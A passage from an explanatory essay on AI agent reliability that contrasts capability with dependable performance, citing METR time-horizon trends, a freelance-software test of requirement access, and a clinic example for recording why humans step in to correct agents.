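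The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue instead that being able to do a task is different from doing it reliably, and that progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they and their colleagues examine whether agents get the same result on repeated runs, cope with small changes in conditions, fail in predictable ways and keep their errors from doing serious harm. They found that these qualities had improved much less than accuracy. On this view, people are still needed to catch failures and notice unstated requirements.

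*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website about Lopopolo's account, suggests that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most, and needn't try to eliminate it.

Both sides accept that agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, but they expect different results if an agent retries its failed tasks with everything it lacked the first time. If access is the problem, the same model should now complete most of them. SWE-Clar, the test with freelance software jobs, came close to this experiment. Its two small models failed about half as often when they had the complete requirements from the start as when they had to ask for them. With complete requirements, a stronger model might fail even less often.

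They also disagree about how long it will take agents to go from usually succeeding to nearly always succeeding. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at about the same rate. If the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, it is three doublings behind, or about 11 months at the latest pace. An optimist can reasonably expect that agents will do four times out of five next year what they do half the time today. But on the same curve the 99% horizon is ten doublings behind, or about three years, and the clinic's text messages need better than 99% reliability. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument gives a reason to doubt that the horizons at higher reliability levels will grow as fast.

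Judgement is a third point of disagreement, because giving a model access can't make up for a lack of it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on such open-ended tasks. But models are improving here too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

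DeepMind's 88% figure doesn't establish whether the company could let agents do more now. It could if people mostly approved good changes out of habit, but not if they mostly caught mistakes. The clinic can distinguish these cases by recording, each time a person steps in, whether the agent lacked permission, lacked a fact that somebody knew, or had what it needed and still got it wrong. After three months, the manager would know whether to spend money on better access, on writing down the clinic's rules, or on more of the receptionist's time.
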